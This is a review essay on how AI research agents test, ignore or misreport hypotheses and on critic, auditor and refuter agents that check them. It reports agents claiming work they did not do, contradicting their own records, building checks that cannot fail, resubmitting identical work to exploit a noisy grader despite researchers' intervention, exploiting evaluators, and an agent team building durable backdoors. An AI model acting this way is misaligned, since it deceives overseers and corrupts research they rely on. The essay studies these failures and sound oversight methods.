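Some agents ran a good test and then dismissed the result. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum of such a molecule. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

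### How far to trust the rates

A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that collects 20 results per run and overlooks each with 5% probability would ignore evidence in about 64% of its traces (1 − 0.95²⁰), even though it used nearly all its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, made more tool calls than the others and so had more results to overlook, which probably helps explain why it does worst on this measure.

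The annotation may also make agents look worse than they were. A claim counts as untested when an arrow is missing, and the annotating model was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels, but they seem to have judged the arrows it drew, which is a poor way to find the ones it missed. If it missed many, the true rates of untested claims and ignored evidence are lower than those in the table, and the true rate of revision is higher.

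The study used models that are now old, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The agents had only 20 to 40 model calls per task, and none of the eight domains is alignment research. The study is good evidence that these models often left hypotheses untested, but the 53% figure is not an estimate for a current AAR.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that stronger models know more and execute procedures better than weaker ones, but reason in much the same way. This is hard to accept without qualification, because in their own table Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Malformed responses may account for some of this gap, since they appeared in 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces.

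### Newer models on unsolved problems

Nobody seems to have repeated the graph analysis on current models. The closest substitute is *Into the Unknown*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They asked scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then attempted all 15 projects, knowing the conditions in advance and with no time limit.

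None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90, the paper didn't match its code, in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not done. One failed item was enough to fail the check, but even when Lee and colleagues allowed a tenth of the items to fail, six of the nine agents had no passing papers.

GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and Claude Opus 4.8 on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead may be somewhat inflated. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the AARs in the August 2026 alignment study, and its result here is a good reason for that study's separate scoring program and monitors.

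The researchers also read 64 traces by hand and found "lenient self-verification" in 58 of them. In these traces, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. The researchers drew the sample from 105 of the 135 submissions, so it may not represent the newest agents well.

One example is a test that could not fail. Claude Fable 5 planned to evaluate four families of mathematical functions at two problem sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the launch script as the list of experiments. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent continued to rely on the checker in later reviews.

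In 34 of the 64 traces, the agents recognized a shortfall and reported it instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method beat the baseline on one split of the data, lost to it on the full dataset, and did worse on all three materials the agent had held back for testing transfer. It reported this and stopped. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the scientist wanted a method that works. But the agent ran tests that could refute its hypothesis and reported that they did, so an AAR that behaved this way would be trustworthy, even if its results were disappointing.

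### Familiar laws and contrary data

A test is also of little use if the agent already believes the answer. To study this, Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built pairs of simulated worlds. One world in each pair follows a familiar physical law, while its "twisted twin" follows a slightly different one. For instance, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in the familiar world and with the distance to the power of 2.3 in its twin.

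The agent, a version of Claude Code with data analysis tools, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report the law behind them. Chauhan scores each answer on whether the law predicts how the observed motion continues and what happens from new starting conditions, and separately on whether it is the law that generated the data.

The plan was for 60 trials, covering six types of law with five random seeds and two worlds each. Only 22 had graded results when Chauhan wrote the paper, and 20 of these were twins. The agent's law predicted well enough in eight of the 20 and was the right law in five.

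| Twisted law | Predicted well | Found the right law |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other types | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For drag, the familiar law makes resistance proportional to speed, and the twisted law makes it proportional to speed to the power of 1.6. In one trial the agent fitted the exponent freely and got about 1.54, close to the true value, but reported the familiar law because it was simpler. That law still passed the prediction test, with errors of 2% and 8% against a limit of 10%, so the prediction test was not a severe test of the exponent.

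The gravity results, by contrast, show that agents can give up even a hypothesis as familiar as Newton's inverse-square law when the data conflict with it. In one trial, the agent noticed that the orbit slowly rotated, used this to reject the inverse-square law, and arrived at an exponent of about 2.30. Most of the correct laws that agents found in the gravity trials still failed the prediction test, possibly because small errors in the other constants grew over several orbits.

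Chauhan doesn't claim that familiarity caused the wrong answers. Supporting that claim would require the matching trials in familiar worlds, and only two of the 30 were complete. The agent might also have failed on the springs because the observations contained too little information to tell the laws apart, and the planned check for this was unfinished too.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that every hypothesis its agent initially rated as very likely ended up with the verdict "supported". Either the agent judged its hypotheses well or it never tested the likely ones hard enough to overturn them.

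### Agents in interpretability and alignment research

The evidence from alignment and related work is less systematic but closer to the question. In 2025, Goodfire described three ways in which its interpretability agents went wrong:

- *Shortcutting* means cutting corners to produce a result. One agent that couldn't download a dataset proposed drawing the trend it expected to see.
- *P-hacking* here means giving negative results a positive spin, for example by building the write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked.
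- *"Eureka"-ing* means mistaking a bug for a breakthrough.

Trehan and Chopra saw similarly overstated write-ups in their machine-learning projects. All three habits make a hypothesis look better tested than it is, but neither group measured how common these habits are.

Arcadia Impact's three case studies show more of how such behavior develops during a run. In each run, a small team of Claude agents submitted findings to a shared leaderboard. The researchers occasionally copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do. An agent can lie when asked, so the submissions are better evidence than the answers.

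In the first case, the agents had to teach a model sets of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing member. The score rose steadily, but one agent abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another stopped using the public test and optimized directly for the held-out score. A third decided the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. These submissions didn't test a hypothesis, because the agent already believed the differences between their scores were due to chance.

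In the third case, this behavior dominated the run. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model scored the result. The agents soon worked out that the scoring was noisy and began resubmitting the same post to get a higher score. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The researchers intervened and asked for good research, but the agents prioritized their original instruction to maximize the score. A rerun with another model and no intervention had much the same outcome.

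The second case went far better, by accident. The agents had to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, and make it survive later fine-tuning. The researchers' test was too easy, and scores reached the maximum almost immediately. Since the agents could no longer raise their scores, they built their own, stronger fine-tuning attacks, tested their backdoors against them, and used the results to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning doesn't remove. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new team also concluded that the test was too easy and built harder ones.

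This run is the clearest example in the alignment work of agents making their own tests more severe. Without being asked, they replaced a test that every method passed with one that a weak method would fail. Arcadia Impact considers the run by far its most successful.

### Rejecting ideas on weak evidence

Agents can also be too quick to give up a hypothesis. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which agents were given the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, and the paper's authors graded what the agents wrote. The two questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credits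 for graphics processors.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this general claim "a huge leap".

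A rough calculation supports Nguyen. If all six approaches could have worked, but each small experiment had only a 20% chance of detecting it, all six experiments would still fail about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A severe test of "this approach doesn't work" has to be one that a working approach would probably pass. Weak experiments often fail even when the approach works, so their failures are little evidence against it.

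Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, although seven of 11 collaborators had predicted *p*-hacking or cherry-picking before the experiment. The agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the data contradicted them. The personas agent even ran a demanding comparison with a rival method, using the same amount of training for both, and the result overturned its own main claim.

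The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result, but its experiments were again too small. It spent its entire budget for model calls in just over two days, most of it before it started testing its best candidate at a larger scale.

This evidence comes from two projects and a handful of runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. Still, any reader can check that the datasets were too small.

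Newer models still have this problem. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rerunning a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake within minutes. GPT-6 Astra was also the most reliable agent in the study by Lee and colleagues, so an agent can report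 its results accurately and still fail to consider what else might have caused them.

### Is it the model or the score?

There are two main explanations for why agents leave hypotheses untested. One is that training taught the model to produce conclusions but not to test them. The other is that people tell agents to raise a score, and testing an explanation usually doesn't raise it.

Ríos-García and colleagues favor the first. They estimate that a model's reasoning ability, measured with separate quiz questions, accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in results, compared with 1.5% for the scaffold. But those results measure how often agents solved the tasks, not how often they tested their hypotheses. Both scaffolds were also simple, and the graphs came from only one of them. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that a different scaffold would leave the habits unchanged.

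*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model might acquire the habit. Published papers mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so a model trained on them rarely sees a scientist give up a hypothesis. Later training on human preferences then pushes its answers towards consensus. Two of these researchers also worked on the trace study, so the two papers are not independent support.

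Better evidence comes from a setting with no score. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent papers. Human authors predicted that an expected effect would be absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had made such a prediction, no model did. This suggests a bias towards positive claims that exists before any experiment begins. Models without preference training were not consistently better, which counts against the part of Bisht and colleagues' explanation that concerns preference training, but not the part about published papers.

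The shadow evaluations also support the first explanation. Those agents had to satisfy a review form but were not competing on a leaderboard, and models from two companies ran the same kind of weak experiment. In the study by Lee and colleagues, agents given identical instructions produced anywhere from no honest papers to 11 out of 15. Each company's models mostly ran in that company's own scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 shared a scaffold and still had different results.

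The backdoor run is the best evidence for the second explanation. The agents did good research once they could no longer improve their score, and did so again in the rerun. In the blog-post case, one agent that restarted with an empty memory began collecting new data instead of resubmitting old work. When it then lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing the score. A fixed habit of the model would not explain these switches.

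Instructions had a similar effect in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, where Claude Code declared support for a hypothesis far more often when they told it to select results that fitted. But agents working toward a score can still test their hypotheses. In the April 2026 weak-to-strong study, agents that were free to choose their own workflow often ran small tests of their premises before committing to a long run.

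The two explanations probably account for different failures. Agents run weak tests, accept the first explanation and overlook contrary results even when there is no score to raise, so these failures seem to come largely from the models themselves. Resubmitting identical work to exploit noise makes sense only if there is a score. The two explanations may overlap, though, because developers train models with reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, and a model could carry the habit of chasing a score into work that has none.

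The comparison between Arcadia Impact's runs is suggestive but not controlled, because the runs differed in their tasks as well as their scores. It is much easier to think of a harder test for a backdoor than for an essay with a fixed conclusion. Arcadia Impact also suspects that asking agents to argue for one side may have encouraged them to cut corners.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same task to two models, with and without a visible score, and planting a false premise in the instructions. In the honesty example, the instructions could state that the benchmark counts evasive answers as lies. The researchers would then measure the share of runs in which the agent performs a check that could expose the error. If the visible score discourages checking, hiding it should raise that share for both models. If the cause is the model itself, the share should differ between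 models and hardly change when the score is hidden. With 40 runs per condition, a rise from 30% to 60% would be nearly three standard errors.

The remedy depends on why agents fail to test their hypotheses. Hiding the score or revealing less of it takes little effort, but it can only help with failures that the score causes. If a model doesn't think of the test that would refute its explanation, a person or another system has to require it.

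## Using a second agent to criticise or refute the work

The other system is usually a second agent, which can do one of three jobs:

- A *critic* reads the report and looks for weaknesses.
- An *auditor* compares the report with the code and the trace.
- A *refuter* runs new experiments meant to break the claim.

In the running example, a good critic would notice that the AAR credits its 4-point gain to candour but never counts the answers that state a belief. An auditor would check that the 64 appears in the logs, that the training data match their description, and that the agent didn't try 19 other mixes first. If everything matches, the report is accurate, but the honesty claim is still untested, because the logs contain only the tests that someone ran.

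A refuter would count the answers that state a belief. If the rate fell from 40% to 34%, the agent's explanation is wrong. If it rose, the refuter could then train the model on a placebo version of the texts. The count needs no new training if the agent saved its answers, so an auditor could easily do it too. But the count is a new test that could contradict the claim, so an auditor that runs it is acting as a refuter.

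Most second agents so far have been critics or auditors. The monitors that Chen and colleagues used are auditors, since they compare code with mini-papers and search traces for cheating. No agent in that study was assigned to try to refute the explanations given for the winning methods. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, independent checks for confounding factors in agent-designed comparisons are "close to absent".

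### Critics that approve too much

A critic can start work before anyone has run an experiment, when the plan is easiest to change. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well 12 language models do this. For each of 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026, a model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. The 12 models then had to judge whether the experiments could adequately test the hypothesis. The conference reviewers' soundness scores served as the answer key.

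Ho and colleagues tried a standard prompt and a harsher one, which told the models to call a proposal weak unless it was clearly strong.

| Prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Harsher | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

The harsher prompt got rid of most false approvals, but the models then rejected almost two-thirds of the sound proposals. On average, they were no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones (last column). GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the harsher one. Claude Opus 4.6 did benefit, with its difference rising from 25 to 39 points, so the effect of a harsher prompt has to be measured for each model.

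The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores may reflect things a critic could not have known from the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. All 12 models are now fairly old, and newer ones may be stricter.

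The models did detect obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The flaw in the honesty example is much less obvious, because an honesty benchmark looks like the right way to test an honesty claim.

Critics seem to do better when they calculate as well as read. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested three frontier models on real papers with four types of planted error. Given the same one-sentence prompt, the models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. A different prompt, which led Claude Code to use its tools extensively, raised its detection rate by more than 30 points. Recalculation can reveal errors in the numbers a paper reports, but it can't supply numbers the paper didn't need.

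### What logs and code add

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper being audited. They first looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects. They invented the test task, deciding whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a string of colored shapes, so that neither system could have memorised it.

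- *Choosing favorable benchmarks.* Each system had to pick four benchmarks out of 20. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four on the list in 82.4% of its selections.
- *Leaking test data into training.* The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that scored well above 80% or 70% had to be doing something wrong. Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one and did not always disclose it. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs.
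- *Misusing metrics.* Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering of two metrics. The choice often depended on which one the prompt listed first.
- *Selecting after seeing the test results.* The researchers took five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of trials, having never chosen it before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

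They then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. The table shows how often the model judged correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
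| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model performed close to chance when it had only the paper. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30.0% of the clean ones. If only one project in ten had a given fault, about 78% of its flags would be false alarms. The conditions also favored the model in some ways, because the prompt named the fault to look for, and the researchers planted some of the faults themselves and edited the logs to match.

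An auditor can also check whether each number in a report belongs where it appears. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes a fabricated number, which no run produced, from a misattributed one, which a run produced but the report assigns to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the logs will expose a fabricated number, but a misattributed one will be there, so the auditor also has to check which run it came from.

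### Auditing after and during a run

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, built a much more thorough auditor. It looks for 14 kinds of violation:

| Stage | Violations |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Presenting known work as new; claiming novelty without a proper search |
| Literature | Invented or incorrect citations; citing a source for something it doesn't support |
| Experiments | Breaking the task's rules; inventing results; omitting bad results; designing a test that favors the conclusion; changing the design to suit the results; using test data to shape the method; exploiting the evaluator; altering the evaluator |
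| Writing | Misdescribing the work; overstating what it shows |

GLM-5.3 goes through the whole trace in segments and proposes violations, with evidence for each. GPT-5.6 Sol then checks the proposals and searches for anything GLM-5.3 missed. Siow and colleagues compared RIDAR's findings with the judgement of 17 human experts on 60 traces. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of its findings matched one of theirs (an F1 score of 85.2%).

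They then ran it on 300 new traces from six combinations of model and scaffold. It found violations in 299 of them, about 13 per trace. The count includes minor errors, such as a citation with the wrong year, but 57.6% of the findings concerned misdescribed or overstated work. In 88% of the runs on one set of machine-learning competitions, the agent let test data shape its method or exploited the evaluator. The researchers had left the test answers accessible to see whether agents would use them.

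RIDAR can also work during a run, with GLM-5.3 alone monitoring the agent and sending it corrections. Across 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 (36.8%). Most of the improvement came from better citations and more accurate descriptions of the work. In eight pairs, the corrected run had more violations, and the live version had failed to detect 85.1% of those violations. The 36.8% may be somewhat too high because GLM-5.3 both gave the feedback and proposed the violations for the final count, so an agent could have learned to satisfy GLM-5.3 in particular.

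Two parts of RIDAR come close to requiring a severe test. The first is a violation listed in the table, designing a test that favors the conclusion, which Siow and colleagues contrast with "a fair test that could fail". The second is that the auditor must ask whether each causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause. In the honesty report, this question should lead the auditor to flag the agent's sentence about stating beliefs as overstated. The agent could then fix the violation by deleting the sentence, which would make the report more accurate without showing whether the model had become more candid.

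### The case for trying to break every claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend their effort on refutation. They write about fields such as biomedicine, where agents mostly analyse existing data:

1. A coding agent improves by running its program, because each failed test rules out a wrong version.
2. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such check. More analysis mostly adds plausible stories.
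3. What would rule those stories out are experiments that nobody ran or published, and a reader can't see what is missing.
4. In the past, researchers had an excuse for skipping such checks, because serious attempts at refutation took a lot of time. An agent that can produce an analysis at almost no cost can also attack it at almost no cost.
5. So a claim should count as complete only when it comes with the best available attempt to refute it.

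Under this *falsification-first* standard, authors would submit a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would have their own agent try to refute the main claim.

To show how easily agents produce stories, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other that there is no such link. The first found that 10 extra units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (*p* = 0.0006), while the second found practically no difference (*p* = 0.855).

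The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its estimate per unit of vitamin D. Rescaled to 10 units, its 95% interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which just includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent therefore failed to confirm the link but didn't refute it. The example also shows a weakness of the proposal. An agent told to refute a claim can choose its analysis to get the desired answer, just like an agent told to support it.

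The fourth step needs adjusting for alignment research, where a new training run costs money. But unlike an agent with a fixed health survey, an AAR can change the training data and see what happens, so it can run the discriminating experiments that Fa and Culjak consider essential.

### POPPER: a sequence of tests with a limit on false positives

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present the most developed system of this kind, which they call POPPER. It starts from a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling molecule in the immune system), and a *null hypothesis*, in this case that the gene does not. It then repeats these steps:

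1. A design agent proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, and a test of it. The agent sees the names of the columns in the datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test because of how it will turn out.
2. Another model checks whether the null hypothesis really implies the statement under test. If the link is too weak, it discards the test.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, which gives a *p*-value.
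4. POPPER turns the *p*-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false positives, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and declares the original one validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

The conversion in step 4 is

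*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published example is consistent with κ = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. A *p*-value of 1 halves the total, and a *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5.

| Test of the link between ZAP70 and interleukin-2 | *p* | *e* | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does gene activity correlate across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
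| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues give no *p*-value for the third test, but their final product is correct only if that test counted as a *p*-value of 1. The product reaches the threshold, which is 10 with α at 0.1, so the hypothesis passes.

The limit on false positives holds because e-values average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true and the test is sound, and so does their product. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 10. This remains true if the agent checks the product after every test and stops as soon as it likes the result, whereas an ordinary *p*-value doesn't protect against false positives from stopping this way.

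The guarantee makes it harder for a single test to pass on its own. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the test's *p*-value has to be 0.0025 or less.

Huang and colleagues checked the limit in practice by shuffling the data to destroy any real relationships and counting how often POPPER still validated a hypothesis. They set α at 10% and used two sets of hypotheses about immune genes and a mixed set called DiscoveryBench.

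| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| True hypotheses validated | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER stayed close to its limit and found more than half of the true hypotheses. It was 9.7 times faster than the nine biologists and statisticians who did the interleukin-2 task. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, although with so few people only a large difference would have shown up.

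The relevance check matters because the guarantee does not hold if the tests have little to do with the hypothesis. The agents also have to be competent. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER validated 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The most common causes of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed were misread *p*-values (35.9%) and ineffective tests (28.1%).

### Which hypothesis the test can refute

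Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis of no effect rather than the hypothesis it receives. It counts each rejection of the null as evidence for the original hypothesis.

In the honesty example, suppose the null hypothesis is "the new data had no effect on the model". POPPER could test whether the score rose, whether the answers became longer and whether they contain more hedges. Each test might give a tiny *p*-value, and the product of the corresponding e-values would soon pass 10. But a more evasive model would produce the same results, so POPPER would have validated the claim that the data changed the model without showing that the model became more honest.

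The solution is to make the rival explanation the null hypothesis, so that POPPER has to reject "the model states its belief no more often than before". Suppose the rate rises from 40% to 44% with a standard error of 2 points. The one-sided *p*-value is 0.023, which gives an e-value of 3.3. That isn't enough to reject the null on its own, but if a second set of new questions gives the same result, the product of the two e-values is 11, which is enough.

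Fa and Culjak welcome POPPER but object that its "experiments" have so far only been analyses of existing databases, though Huang and colleagues designed the framework to accept new experiments too. For an AAR, each test could be a new training run, and the agent couldn't look at the data before choosing the test because the data wouldn't exist yet.

### A reviewer from another model family

A language model tends to favor its own output and may repeat its mistakes when checking its own work. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source research system that tries to avoid this by pairing models from different companies. By default, a Claude model does the research and a GPT model reviews it, or the other way round.

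The reviewer reads the files directly, because a summary from the first model would pass on that model's interpretation of the work. Depending on the settings, it sees only the manuscript, the manuscript and the results, or the entire code. It can start each round with no memory of earlier ones or keep track of its previous criticisms. It gives the work a score and a list of fixes, some of which may require new experiments.

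ARIS also has a three-stage audit. The reviewer first checks the evaluation code for problems such as answer keys that a model wrote itself. It then judges whether the results support each claim fully, partly or not at all. Finally, a fresh copy of the reviewer compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw files. Yang and colleagues added these checks because the model doing the research would use "various methods to deceive the reviewers" to improve its score quickly.

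The evidence that all this helps is very thin. Yang and colleagues document one overnight run, in which the reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that its evidence didn't support. Removing those claims is a good sign, but the higher score isn't, since the first model was revising the paper to raise that reviewer's score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the run is not causal evidence that a reviewer from another model family is better than one from the same family.

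RIDAR also uses models from different companies, but its experiments don't settle whether a reviewer from a different model family finds more flaws either. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of violations found fell by 28.9 percentage points, so the choice of reviewer can matter a lot even within one family. A proper test would give reviewers of equal ability the same flawed reports, half of them written by models from the reviewer's own family, and count the flaws they find.

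An agent meant to refute work should get credit for showing that a claim is false. *ScientistTwo* (2026) presents an agent that runs extra experiments in response to simulated peer reviews, but the evaluation measures whether acceptance rates go up. An experiment can raise the acceptance rate by satisfying a reviewer, so running more experiments doesn't by itself make a reviewing system a refuter.

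### Shared blind spots

In all these systems, the second agent may miss the same errors as the first. Choosing another company's model may not solve this, because models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The blind spot is most damaging for critics, whose output is an opinion. A refuter is less exposed, because the result of its experiment doesn't depend on what it believes. A copy of the AAR that is convinced the model became more candid will still find 34% when it counts the answers, if that is the rate. But the blind spot does affect which experiment it thinks of running. A person can therefore help a great deal by adding one rival explanation to the list, without running or analysing anything.

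Researchers can also measure blind spots by planting false claims. Let *r* be the share of false claims that the refuter breaks, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly breaks. When a claim survives, the odds that it is true increase by a factor of

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

If the refuter refutes 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones, survival multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9.5. If it refutes only 30% of false claims, the factor is less than 1.4, so survival is very weak evidence. In the honesty example, researchers could train a model to evade, give the refuter a report that calls the model more honest, and measure how often the refuter catches the false claim. The planted claims have to be subtle, though. GPT-5.4, for example, rejected almost every proposal with a severe planted mismatch but approved 35% of the naturally weak ones.

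### Refutations that are weak or wrong

An agent may also try to refute a claim using tests that the claim would pass even if it were false. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) builds on a classic psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Many guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12. The real rule is any increasing sequence, so the test passes even though the guess is wrong. Only a sequence that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow.

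An AAR could make the same error with its explanation that admissions of mistakes raise the honesty score. Training on a hundred new sets of admissions might raise the score every time, even if any careful first-person text would raise it too. The refuter has to try texts *without* admissions, as the placebo does.

An agent that knows the rival hypotheses may still be unable to design a test that separates them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports on agents that had to work out the mechanism of a chemical reaction by choosing experiments. The weaker agents could often explain how the competing hypotheses differed, but they had trouble designing an experiment to tell them apart. The strongest agents did well at both, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

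The order of work also matters. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) requires an agent to predict what an action will do and list specific ways the prediction could fail before it looks at any evidence. When a model raises concerns and checks them in the same step, it tends to raise only those that look easy to resolve. Listing the possible failures first works like preregistration for the refuter, and it also restrains an agent that tries to refute the claim by any means, as in the vitamin D example.

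Agents that refute claims make ordinary mistakes too. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from the 2026 conference. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the 2,226 papers, but independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one verdict against a paper because the agent had compared running times in different units. A refutation therefore needs auditing as much as the original claim does, and the original agent should have a chance to reply.

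### Cost and when to stop

Trying to refute every method would take a lot of compute. In the August 2026 alignment study, the AARs tried 1,601 methods at about half an hour of training each, or roughly 800 hours in total. If each attempted refutation took ten training runs, five with a placebo and five with the real data, testing all the methods would take about 8,000 hours. Only the ten winning methods mattered in the end, and testing those would take about 50 hours, or 6% of the original training time. Some of the best tests, such as counting stated beliefs in saved answers, need no training.

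Refutation has no natural stopping point, because there is always another rival explanation to test. A refuter that keeps going will eventually appear to refute a true claim by chance.

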